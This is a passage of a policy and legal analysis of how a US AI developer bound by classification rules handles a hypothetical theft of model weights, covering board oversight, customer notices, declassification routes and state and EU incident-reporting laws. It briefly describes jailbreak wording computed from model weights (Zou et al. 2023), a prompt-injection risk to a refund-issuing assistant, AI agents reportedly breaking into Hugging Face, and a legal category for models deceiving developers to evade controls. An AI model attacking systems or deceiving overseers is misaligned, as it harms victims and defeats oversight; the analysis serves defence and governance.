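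OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. The plaintiff must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

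*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks at the centre of a company's business. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Weight security is probably as central to a company whose main product is a model.

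Delaware judges have rarely held directors responsible for hacking. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach government agencies and companies. The board had paid little attention to cybersecurity, but the court did not find bad faith.

Two other Delaware rules seem to conflict directly with classification. Directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) the Court of Chancery called this right "essentially unfettered". The same court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to those above them. A chief executive who knows about the theft would normally have to tell the board.

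Federal secrecy law takes priority over both rules. A state-law duty can't oblige an officer to commit a federal crime, and an excluded director would struggle to demand documents after the board had formally resolved that she did not need them. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on this exact conflict, but an officer who follows the classification rules and tells the board everything else should be safe.

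It is less clear whether the board is still overseeing the company, but in law it probably is if the directors knew about the gap and arranged for somebody to cover it. At Blue Bell nobody had made any such arrangement. An AI developer's directors could show that they had considered classified incidents, appointed someone to receive the reports, and asked to hear about the consequences. They also get some regular information under the regulation, because each year the senior management official must certify that the company has inspected its own security programme and briefed the other key managers on the results. Those managers include directors, though any who are excluded from classified information could receive only an unclassified version.

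But a board that can't learn about the theft can't judge how the chief executive handled it. Suppose that six months earlier she refused the security team's request for money to review the serving software. The refusal is unclassified and appears in the budget papers, but the directors don't know that a flaw in that software led to the loss of the weights, so they have no reason to ask about the refusal. She could also claim that a subject is classified when it is merely embarrassing. The rule against classifying information to hide mistakes applies to officials, not to executives who exaggerate how much is classified. Directors can reduce this risk by asking the security officer to confirm separately that an official or a classification guide supports each refusal to answer. This is a weak check, though, because the chief executive appoints the security officer.

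### Yahoo and Qwest

A 2016 report about Yahoo shows what can happen when only a few people in a company know a government secret. That October, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. According to his sources, chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell had the email engineers write it without involving the security team. The security staff found the program within weeks and thought hackers had installed it. Security chief Alex Stamos resigned after he learned that Mayer had approved it, and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read stored emails. Yahoo called the article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems.

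Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the case concerned a surveillance demand rather than a theft, but the security team's mistake would be easy to repeat after a weight leak. If cleared engineers start making urgent, unexplained changes to the serving software, their uncleared colleagues may suspect an intruder and call in an outside forensic firm. The developer should ask the agency early on to let it inform at least one senior person on the commercial security team, who could stop a false alarm. If the Reuters account is right, bypassing security staff also removed a chance to catch the flaw before the program went live.

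Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company in Denver, sold about $52 million of shares in early 2001. Prosecutors said he knew that the company would probably miss its revenue targets. His lawyers wanted to show that he had been optimistic because he knew about classified government contracts, and he claimed that the National Security Agency had withheld work after he refused a request he thought illegal. The jury heard almost none of this and convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading in April 2007. An appeal panel ordered a new trial in 2008 because of a dispute over an expert witness, but the full court reinstated the conviction the next year. The panel had upheld the trial judge's limits on the classified evidence, reasoning that an insider who weighs good secret news against bad has traded on both.

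Anyone at the developer who learns about the theft should therefore stop selling shares at once, including in private sales to investors. An executive who sells and later claims to have known a reassuring secret, such as the agency's belief that it had stopped the thieves, could expect courts to reject that defense, as they rejected Nacchio's. The company's lawyers should also ban some people who don't know about the theft from trading, because otherwise the list of banned people would reveal who knows.

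### Ways to involve the board

The most thorough solution is a committee of cleared directors that could review the classified reports, question the chief executive, and recommend a decision to the full board. Delaware law lets a board delegate work to a committee and protects directors who rely on it in good faith. The Government Security Committee is a useful model. The facility security officer advises it and attends its meetings, and its chair must agree before management can appoint or replace that officer. That would make it harder for a chief executive to punish the officer for being candid.

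A committee of directors with clearances could not explain its recommendation to the other directors, who would have to trust it. The directors most likely to have clearances are former officials, some of whom may sympathise with the agency more than with the company's customers. They could also lose their clearances if they said too much. The committee's lawyers would need clearances as well, and the agency could still decide that the committee's members had no need to know.

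A chief executive can instead give the whole board an unclassified summary of the consequences without the causes. It might cover the revenue at risk, the engineering work required and the ban on selling shares. The directors could then manage the company's money and staff sensibly, though they could not tell whether the response was proportionate or whether anyone was to blame. The summary could become classified by compilation if it mentioned a likely loss of government revenue alongside an urgent replacement of the serving software. The agency should approve the text, and the chief executive should not take questions about it, because the directors could infer where the secret lay from which questions were refused.

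She could also ask for approval without giving reasons. This is quick and discloses the least, but it gives the board little basis for a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting without studying the terms. Many companies have since amended their charters to protect directors from damages for carelessness, so their financial risk is smaller now. But if the board approves requests it cannot examine, the chief executive is making the decision alone. A request without reasons is therefore best kept for small, reversible steps, such as an emergency engineering budget that the board will review in a month.

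Interim clearances would let more directors receive classified information. The government can grant one before it finishes a background investigation if it has found nothing adverse, and the clearance normally lasts no more than a year. Non-citizens can't get one, and access to the most tightly controlled intelligence requires a further decision by whoever controls that intelligence. Getting an interim clearance may still take longer than the emergency. If the government withdraws it, the director can't appeal, and she must leave any management post that requires a clearance or the company may lose its own interim clearance.

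### OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that are meant to put safety before profit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to delay a model's release. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, it is a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the operating company. Its members in 2025 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, so at least one member was used to handling classified information.

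The committee's power makes its members difficult to exclude. An exclusion resolution has to declare that the excluded person could not harm the company's performance of its classified contracts, and members of a committee that can stop a model's release arguably could. The government might insist on clearing them instead. Because the Foundation is a separate legal entity, it might need its own clearance before the operating company could share anything classified with the committee.

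The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have less access to the facts than directors do, because they lack directors' inspection rights. They have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. If they can't learn about a theft, they could reappoint the people responsible for it. Because choosing directors gives the trustees indirect influence over management, the government could treat them as key management personnel and either clear or exclude them. The trustees' access matters less now that the Defense Department has moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic, but it would matter more if the company took on that work again.

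Both companies have since promised more board oversight. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find, according to the wording quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal).

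None of the four layers requires security clearances. An uncleared auditor could examine the developer's commercial systems and truthfully report that they work as intended. The board committee would not learn from this report that the worst failure had happened on a system the auditor could not access. The audit could then make the board less watchful than it would have been without one.

An auditing firm would need its own facility clearance, which the developer could sponsor because it is already a cleared contractor. A self-employed evaluator might work as a cleared consultant instead, but for security purposes the regulation treats a consultant as the hiring company's employee and normally restricts classified work to that company's premises. This is awkward because the evaluator would also have to be independent of the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the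 accord names no common government-appointed auditor. The government could clear such an auditor once for all six companies.

Officials could still solve part of the problem by clearing at least one member of each company's board committee and accepting that she needs to know about incidents involving the company's models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead the working group on the accord. They are well placed to persuade agencies to do this. Clayton has said that dialogue between government and AI companies should be "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk, but that does not commit him to clearing anyone. Crowell & Moring says the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also covers corporate governance and independent evaluation,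 and the bill could make such an arrangement a legal requirement.

### The board in the example case

Suppose the developer has nine directors. One is the chief executive and another is a former defence official with a Top Secret clearance. The board has excluded the other seven, two of whom are not US citizens, from access to classified information.

| Person | Position at the start | What she or he can learn |
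|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Cleared, and accountable for classified operations | What the agency has told the company |
| Facility security officer | Cleared, but not a director | The same, if the agency includes her |
| Former defence official | Cleared, but without a recognised need to know | Classified facts only after the agency or another authorised holder accepts that he needs them |
| Five other US directors | Excluded | The model version, and the flaw if the agency confirms that it is unclassified |
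| Two foreign directors | Excluded, and ineligible for interim clearances | The same as the other excluded directors |

On the first day, the chief executive should ask the agency to accept that the former official needs to know, and to approve a short statement for the whole board. It could say that the company must replace part of its serving software immediately, that management can't discuss all the reasons, and that one director has reviewed them and supports the plan. It would not mention the government or a theft. Some directors may still guess that something has gone wrong on a classified system, and because they haven't signed the SF-312, the government would have less power over them if they talked. The agency may therefore reject the part about the director's review.

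In that case the chief executive could ask for the emergency budget on technical grounds alone, once the agency had confirmed that the description of the flaw was unclassified. She must not make up another reason. Directors may rely on what officers tell them, and a false explanation would breach her duty to the company even if she meant only to protect the secret. If she can't describe the flaw either, she has to make the request without giving reasons, and should ask for no more than the work needs in its first month.

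The former official could question her privately, but he would be the only independent person able to do so, and he might have friends at the agency. The developer should therefore also ask the government to start clearing one of the five excluded Americans. If the government agrees, the board should revoke that American's exclusion. She would probably get interim clearance too late to influence the software decision, but she might still have time to find out why the chief executive had turned down the security team's request for a review six months earlier.

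## Warning other customers

The developer's 40 commercial customers have no contract with the agency and no reason to think anything has happened. Suppose 30 of them use the model on the developer's servers, and the other ten run the serving software and a copy of the model on equipment they control. The developer can repair its own servers without involving the 30, but the other ten have to install the repair themselves, and engineers usually want a reason before they interrupt a working system.

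### What customers need to know in order to act

The table lists the useful precautions, and the least that a customer would have to know to take each one.

| Precaution | The least the customer needs to know | Classified facts required |
|---|---|---|
| Install the corrected software | Which versions have the flaw, which version corrects it, and the deadline | None, if the agency confirms that the technical description is unclassified |
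| Replace keys and passwords | Which ones the flaw could expose | None |
| Watch for a stolen copy in use | That somebody outside the developer's control may have the model | The probable copying |
| Stop relying on safeguards that thieves can study | That attackers may find ways round this version's refusals | None for the advice, but the probable copying is the reason for it |

To update, customers need to know which version to install, by when, and what to do in the meantime, such as cutting the server off from outside networks. They would probably move faster if they knew an attacker had already used the flaw, but they can fix it without knowing that.

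The flaw itself is the reason to replace keys. If a request can read memory it should not, it can read any passwords and access keys there, on any server that an attacker can reach. The date of the theft would tell customers how far back to search their logs, but the developer can ask them to search all their logs instead. Its engineers can also attack a test server, record the traces that the attack leaves, and describe them to customers. The agency's logs may show the thieves' network addresses and tools, and the cleared engineers must keep those out of the description.

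Watching for a stolen copy of the model is the only precaution that makes no sense unless customers know the secret, but few of them could do it well. A bank might notice that fraudulent emails had become more convincing, but any good model could have written them. The developer is better placed to search because it can test suspicious online services with questions that its own model answers in unusual ways. If it already did this routinely, continuing would not reveal the secret.

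The safeguards matter more, because an attacker who has the weights can test millions of tricks in private and use the weights to calculate which wording will defeat the model's refusals. On a commercial service, he has to test his tricks on the developer's servers, where staff can notice and ban him. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere calculated such wording on openly available models and tried it on commercial ones. It worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time and on Claude 2 about 2% of the time. A thief would have a better starting point, because the 40 customers use the same model he stole. A customer whose assistant reads incoming email and can issue refunds would be an obvious target.

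The developer would reveal no secret by advising that customer to have a person approve refunds, since the advice is sound for every model. But customers have heard it before, and many will put it off if they don't know about the theft. Moving all 40 customers to a new model version would protect them better than advice, although the 2023 results suggest that some attacks would still work on the new version.

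### Routes for releasing a classified fact

#### Tearlines

A tearline gives the substance of a classified report without the source, the method or operational details. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the body that coordinates US intelligence agencies, issued in 2012. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists still included it in 2026. In the example case a request would go through these steps:

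1. The developer asks the defence agency for a tearline. It explains who would receive the text and what they would do with it, and proposes wording.
2. The defence agency passes the request to the contact point at the intelligence agency that wrote the report. The formal procedure covers requests from one intelligence agency to another, so a defence agency outside that group would probably need a member to forward it.
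3. The requester marks the request routine or urgent. The originating agency generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. An urgent request has to cite an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure.
4. The originating agency approves the wording, works with the requester on changes, or refuses and gives a reason.

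The developer has to ask specifically for an unclassified tearline. The directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible", and a text lowered from Top Secret to Secret still can't be shared with customers who lack clearances. Agencies may also leave out counterintelligence information and anything from the most tightly controlled intelligence channels, which could cover most of what they know about a foreign theft.

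One provision favours the developer because it requires agencies to issue an unclassified tearline with unevaluated threat information that identifies specific American targets or methods of attack. A raw report that someone is exploiting the serving software arguably qualifies. The agency could reply that it has already evaluated the report by checking it against its access logs, or that the rule is meant for threats inside the United States, not theft from a government system.

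A tearline also has to be consistent with the original report, so the agency cannot use one to give customers a cover story.

#### Declassifying one fact

The developer could instead ask for the release of a single fact, ideally that attackers have used the flaw. Customers would then know to act quickly without learning where the attack happened. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, has published a catalogue of exploited flaws since 2021, and its entries do not name the victims. An entry for the serving software would warn customers without the developer having to mention the theft.

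Executive Order 13526, as published by the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office, limits who can declassify a fact. The official who classified it can do so if still in the same post, as can a successor or supervisor with classification authority, or somebody with written authority to declassify. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify facts about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency concerned. These officials must declassify a fact that no longer meets the standards for classification. If it still meets them, the agency head or senior agency official may declassify it in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure, and no court can review that judgement.

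The developer has reason to ask about each fact separately instead of accepting a general refusal. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote in an October memo that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August described overclassification as frequent. Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classification within 180 days, which is too late to help with a current incident.

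McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) notes that Trump's June order on AI also directs agencies to create an AI-cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could become another channel for the warning if its rules let an agency report a flaw without identifying the victim.

#### Emergency release

Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or a designated official disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. The implementing regulation in the eCFR limits both the information and the number of recipients to the minimum. The agency must brief the recipients, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and, in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, keep physical custody of the material. It must also notify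 the originating agency within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days after the release.

The main advantage is speed, because the agency can release even information that it would normally need the originator's permission to pass on, and report the release afterwards. But the information stays classified, as it does under the Department of Homeland Security's version of the rule, according to FindLaw's *Emergency release of classified information*. The recipient can't explain the information to her colleagues, so the agency should choose somebody with the authority to have a server shut down without explaining why.

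This route fits few of the 40 customers. The case for it is strong if a customer uses the serving software to help run a power grid and the agency believes the thieves are about to attack it. A law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts has no such case. The theft of the weights alone is a weak reason to use this route, because telling customers cannot bring the weights back.

#### Clearing a few customer staff

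The government could instead clear one or two people at each customer. Even interim clearances would probably come too late for an urgent update, so the agency should first check which customers already employ cleared people. Banks, telephone companies and defence manufacturers often do. The Department of Homeland Security has also sponsored clearances for people who protect privately owned critical infrastructure.

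An agency that holds another agency's classified report can generally pass it to cleared people at such infrastructure companies without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked it as requiring permission. It can't do this for a foreign company. To reach a customer in Germany, the agency would usually tell the German government, under the separate rules on sharing secrets with other countries, and let German officials decide what to tell the company.

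Clearances suit a customer that has to make a long-term decision, such as whether to keep the model in a hospital system. They achieve little for a software update, because the cleared person would still have to order her engineers to install it without telling them why.

#### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people in danger, but it covers only violence and cannot be enforced in court. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 191 (*Duty to Warn*, 2015) applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The intended victim can be foreign, and the target can be a place of business. An agency can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or methods. Otherwise it must resolve doubts in favour of warning and use an unclassified tearline where possible.

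A weight exposure will seldom meet this test, because stealing a file does not itself injure anyone. The duty could arise later if an agency learned that the thieves planned to use the model to disable a particular hospital's life-support equipment. The agency would then warn the hospital about the attack, but would not have to mention the model.

An article in Defense One (2022) argued that it may be time to extend the duty to warn to cyberattacks, intellectual-property theft and disinformation. It drew on a RAND study that the author's team carried out after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Director of National Intelligence could make the change without Congress. Covering intellectual-property theft would help the developer, which owns the stolen weights, and covering cyberattacks would help the 40 customers. But unless the director also narrowed the waiver for sources and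 methods, agencies could often still use it in a case like this one, which began with an intelligence source.

### Fixing the flaw without explaining it

A developer can still act to protect its customers when it cannot tell them why. It can update the 30 customers' servers overnight, replace their access keys and move them to a new model version. For the ten that run their own software, it can set a date when it will stop supporting the old version.

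Even releasing a fix needs the agency's agreement if the engineers found the flaw because of a classified warning, since anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what the flaw was. The cleared engineers should get permission before they give the fix to uncleared colleagues for release. The agency may object that the thieves will also see the update and realise that somebody has noticed them. Including the fix in a scheduled release with many others makes that less obvious.

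Microsoft did roughly this with EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the National Security Agency (NSA) built around a flaw in Windows. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post report, the agency used the tool for more than five years. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using the tool because it produced so much intelligence. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and the agency eventually warned Microsoft. This account relies on unnamed former officials, and the NSA did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

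Microsoft released the fix on 14 March 2017 in its monthly updates. It credited finders for many of the other flaws but nobody for this one. A spokesperson told Engadget (*Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks*, 2017) that the company may omit a credit when, for example, an employee reports the flaw or the finder asks not to be named. The missing credit therefore revealed little, since it could have had several ordinary explanations.

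The secret lasted a month. In its review of the March updates, the security company Trend Micro highlighted a different fix for the same part of Windows and mentioned this one in passing. When the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on Friday 14 April, security specialists spent the day believing that the flaws the leaked tools exploited were still unpatched. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft had "quietly patched" most of them and announced this only late that evening, in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017).

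On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. It hit more than 300,000 computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, and disrupted British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices.

Many machines were still unprotected. In the Post report that the Daily Herald reprinted, Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, said that the NSA and Microsoft had done their parts, but no senior official had told the world how serious this fix was. That probably explains some of the delay in updating between March and April, but it explains much less after 14 April, when anyone could read that criminals had the tool and that an update would stop it.

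The other causes were practical. Microsoft no longer supported old versions of Windows such as XP, and did not give all their users a fix until the attack had begun. Many organisations test updates before installing them in case they break something, and others had nobody responsible for installing them promptly. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's technology body had told hospitals to update in March and April 2017. The health department had no formal way of checking whether they had, and every infected health organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows.

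The developer is in a much better position than Microsoft was. With ten customers, it can phone each one, send an engineer, and ask for proof of the installed version. Withholding the reason for the update does less harm when the company can check that every customer has installed it. If the developer had sold the software to thousands of firms, it would have a far stronger case for disclosing that attackers had used the flaw.

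EternalBlue also shows why an agency may prefer no fix at all. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". If other governments use the developer's serving software, the agency may want to exploit the flaw itself. In 2014 the White House set up a process for weighing such uses against the risk to the public, and the developer should ask whether its flaw is under review there. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, said that wide use of the affected software should weigh towards disclosure. Fortune reported in May 2017 that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had criticised governments for "stockpiling" flaws. He had a strong point, because keeping a flaw secret protects nobody once thieves know it, as they already do in the example case.

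### What SpaceX could say about Zuma

On 7 January 2018 a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launched Zuma, a classified satellite that Northrop Grumman built for a US agency the government has never named. Within a day or so, news organisations reported that the satellite was lost. SpaceX's other customers wanted to know whether to trust the Falcon 9 with their own satellites.

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the data reviewed so far showed that the Falcon 9 "did everything correctly". She said SpaceX would report it immediately if further review showed otherwise, and that she expected no effect on the launch schedule. She added that the company could not comment further because the payload was classified. Northrop Grumman said it could not discuss classified missions. SpaceX launched another Falcon 9 on 31 January, for a satellite company part-owned by Luxembourg's government. In April the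 Wall Street Journal reported that investigators had tentatively blamed a part that Northrop Grumman had modified to hold and release the satellite. The government has not published its findings.

A true but partial assurance misleads listeners if they will rely on it for a decision that knowing the secret would change. Shotwell's statement does not seem to have misled customers in this way. They were deciding whether to fly on the Falcon 9, and if the Journal was right, the secret concerned equipment that most of them would never use. But by clearing the rocket, the statement cast suspicion on Northrop Grumman, which had made the payload and could not respond.

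The developer cannot make an equally straightforward statement, because the flaw is in its own code. "We have no evidence that anyone has exploited this flaw" would be a lie. "We have no evidence that anyone has exploited this flaw on our commercial servers" might be true, but some readers would miss the qualifier and conclude that nobody had exploited the flaw, while others would notice it and ask whether the flaw had been exploited on other servers.

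"We have found no sign of unauthorised access to your data" is better if the developer has really searched. Most customers will ask about their data first, and the theft from the Secret region does not change the answer. But a customer might take the statement to mean that the model's safeguards are as reliable as before, which the developer has reason to doubt, so the developer should make it only together with its advice about safeguards. If the search does find an intrusion on a commercial server, that is a separate incident, which the developer learned of from its own logs.

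### A notice for the 40 customers

The draft below assumes that the agency has confirmed that the technical description is unclassified but has refused to release anything about the theft. I invented the version number.

> **Urgent security update: please act within 48 hours.** Every version of our serving software before 4.2 has a serious flaw, which version 4.2 fixes. Someone who can send requests to a server may be able to read its memory, including access keys, other users' requests and the model itself. **If we host the model,** we have already updated our servers. Your current access keys will stop working in 48 hours, so please create new ones on your account page. **If you run the software yourself,** install version 4.2 within 48 hours, or disconnect the server from outside networks until you can. Then replace every key, password and certificate on that server, however new. Search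 your logs, as far back as they go, for the request pattern in the attached file, and call us if you find it. We will phone you to confirm that the update is in place. **All customers** should not rely on the model's refusals as their only protection. Have a person approve any payment, deletion or release of personal data that the model proposes. We will publish more technical detail once customers have had time to update.

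The notice omits the following facts.

| Left out | Why | What the customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody probably copied the weights | Classified | The reason for the advice on safeguards, and any chance to look for the copy |
| An attacker has used the flaw | Classified unless the agency releases it | Some urgency, which the deadline and telephone calls partly replace |
| The agency and its system | The link to the theft is classified | Nothing they could act on |
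| The suspected actor | Classified | The chance to check for that group's usual methods |
| The method of detection | Classified | Nothing |
| The date | Classified | A shorter log search |
| The model version, and the plan to retire it | Unclassified separately, but beside this flaw they suggest that the weights are gone | Early notice of the change |

The developer can announce the new model version separately from the warning, but it should show the agency both messages together, because customers will read both. It should not invent a reason for the upgrade. The promise of more technical detail must also be true, so the agency must agree beforehand that the developer can publish it.

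The agency is most likely to strike out the words "and the model itself". The developer should argue for keeping them, because the ten customers with their own copies need to know that the flaw puts those copies at risk. If the agency also strikes out the description of the flaw, the developer can still ask to send a warning that gives only the version number, the deadline and the instructions.

Some customers will ask how the developer found the flaw and whether anyone has used it. If its support staff normally answer such questions, refusing this time will be a clue. A developer that never discusses how it finds flaws, and never comments on attacks against other customers, can give the same answer here without revealing anything. It has to adopt that policy before an incident and apply it to trivial bugs as well. This means customers learn less about the ordinary flaws that nobody has reason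 to hide.

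## Reporting to regulators and investors

Some regulators and investors have a legal right to a report by a fixed date, whereas customers have to rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. These reports usually have to include what happened and when, both of which are classified in the example case.

Deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident, and the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. A 72-hour deadline could therefore start when a cleared engineer learns of an incident, while the compliance staff, who have no clearance, believe there is nothing to report. At least one of the developer's lawyers needs a clearance and the agency's agreement that she needs to know about the incident, so that someone can track the deadlines.

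The dates below assume that the agency tells the cleared staff about the probable copying on Monday 4 January 2027, and that the staff find the flaw on Wednesday 6 January.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's law on frontier models took effect at the start of 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, three days before the example begins. The three share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and they define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four categories:

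- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

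The theft in the example case fits none of them. The first does not apply because nobody has been hurt. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model itself must do something, such as carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property, but people copying a file is not an act of the model. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as damage.

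Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar conclusion about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They noted that three of the four categories require actual harm, and doubted that the attack met every condition of the fourth. They would make model theft reportable even if nobody is harmed. Their reading of the definition is hard to dispute, and a theft by people falls even more clearly outside it, because no model has deceived anyone. On 4 January, therefore, no state requires the developer to report the theft, so there is no required state report for classification to prevent.

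This could change in New York, where the new regulator can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could also change if somebody is hurt. Suppose the agency tells the cleared staff on Monday 1 March that the thieves used the model to plan an attack on a hospital, and that a patient died. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, though the state would need the agency's intelligence to judge whether the attack would have happened without the model.

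| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened, or having reason to believe it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
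| Exception for federal contracts | Yes, where the law strictly conflicts with the contract | No | None in the reporting provisions |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

California's exception applies when its act conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. The DD 254 security form requires approval before the developer releases information about the contract, so a developer with its own defence contract could probably use the exception. But if the developer is a subcontractor to the cloud provider, its contract is with another company and the exception may not apply. It would then have to rely on a separate clause, under which the California act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

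In New York and Illinois, the developer would rely on the US Constitution, under which federal law overrides a state law if nobody can obey both. The person who makes the report could go to prison under federal law, so the argument is strong, although no court appears to have applied it to an AI incident. The developer would still have to report whatever is unclassified, but there may be nothing left to report, because each state requires an explanation of why the incident qualifies, and it qualifies because of the theft and the death, which are classified.

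The developer's staff may not send classified information to a state official who lacks a clearance, even though all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and let officials weigh national security before passing a report on. Those rules protect information only after the state has received it. The federal government can share classified information with some state officials. Under a 2010 executive order, a governor can receive it without a background investigation, and some state security officials hold clearances. Before 4 March, the developer should ask the agency to brief the states itself or to put its refusal in writing.

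Each state also plans to accept compliance with any federal reporting rule it designates as equivalent. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer using the federal route to send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time, which the developer could not do with a classified report. A federal law may also replace the state duties. Spencer Fane (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

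Secrecy also complicates some of the states' routine requirements:

- **Public statements.** All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer releases a replacement model, it has to publish a report on it, and it should not praise its protection of weights in terms that its cleared staff know to be wrong.
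- **Redactions.** A developer may cut national-security information from what it publishes, but must explain the cut as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. If the full text is classified, the developer has to keep it in approved storage.
- **Internal hotlines.** California and Illinois require large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. A cleared engineer who described the theft on an ordinary hotline would be disclosing it to people who may not know.
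- **Audits.** From 2028 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual independent audit, with access to unredacted documents. The developer can insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises, but this does not replace a clearance.

### The European Union's five-day deadline

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The Act, like the American state laws, defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply, goes further by giving signatories five days to report a serious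 cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the exfiltration of its weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. A signatory could argue that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, but it would have to explain why it promised to do more than the Act requires. If the developer is a signatory, its report is due on 9 January. The Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

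Under the Code, an incident report should include the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. Signatories may redact a report as far as other EU law requires, but American classification rules are not EU law. Redaction would not help much, because a report filed under the rule for stolen weights shows that somebody probably stole them, even if every other field is blank.

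#### Does the national-security exclusion apply?

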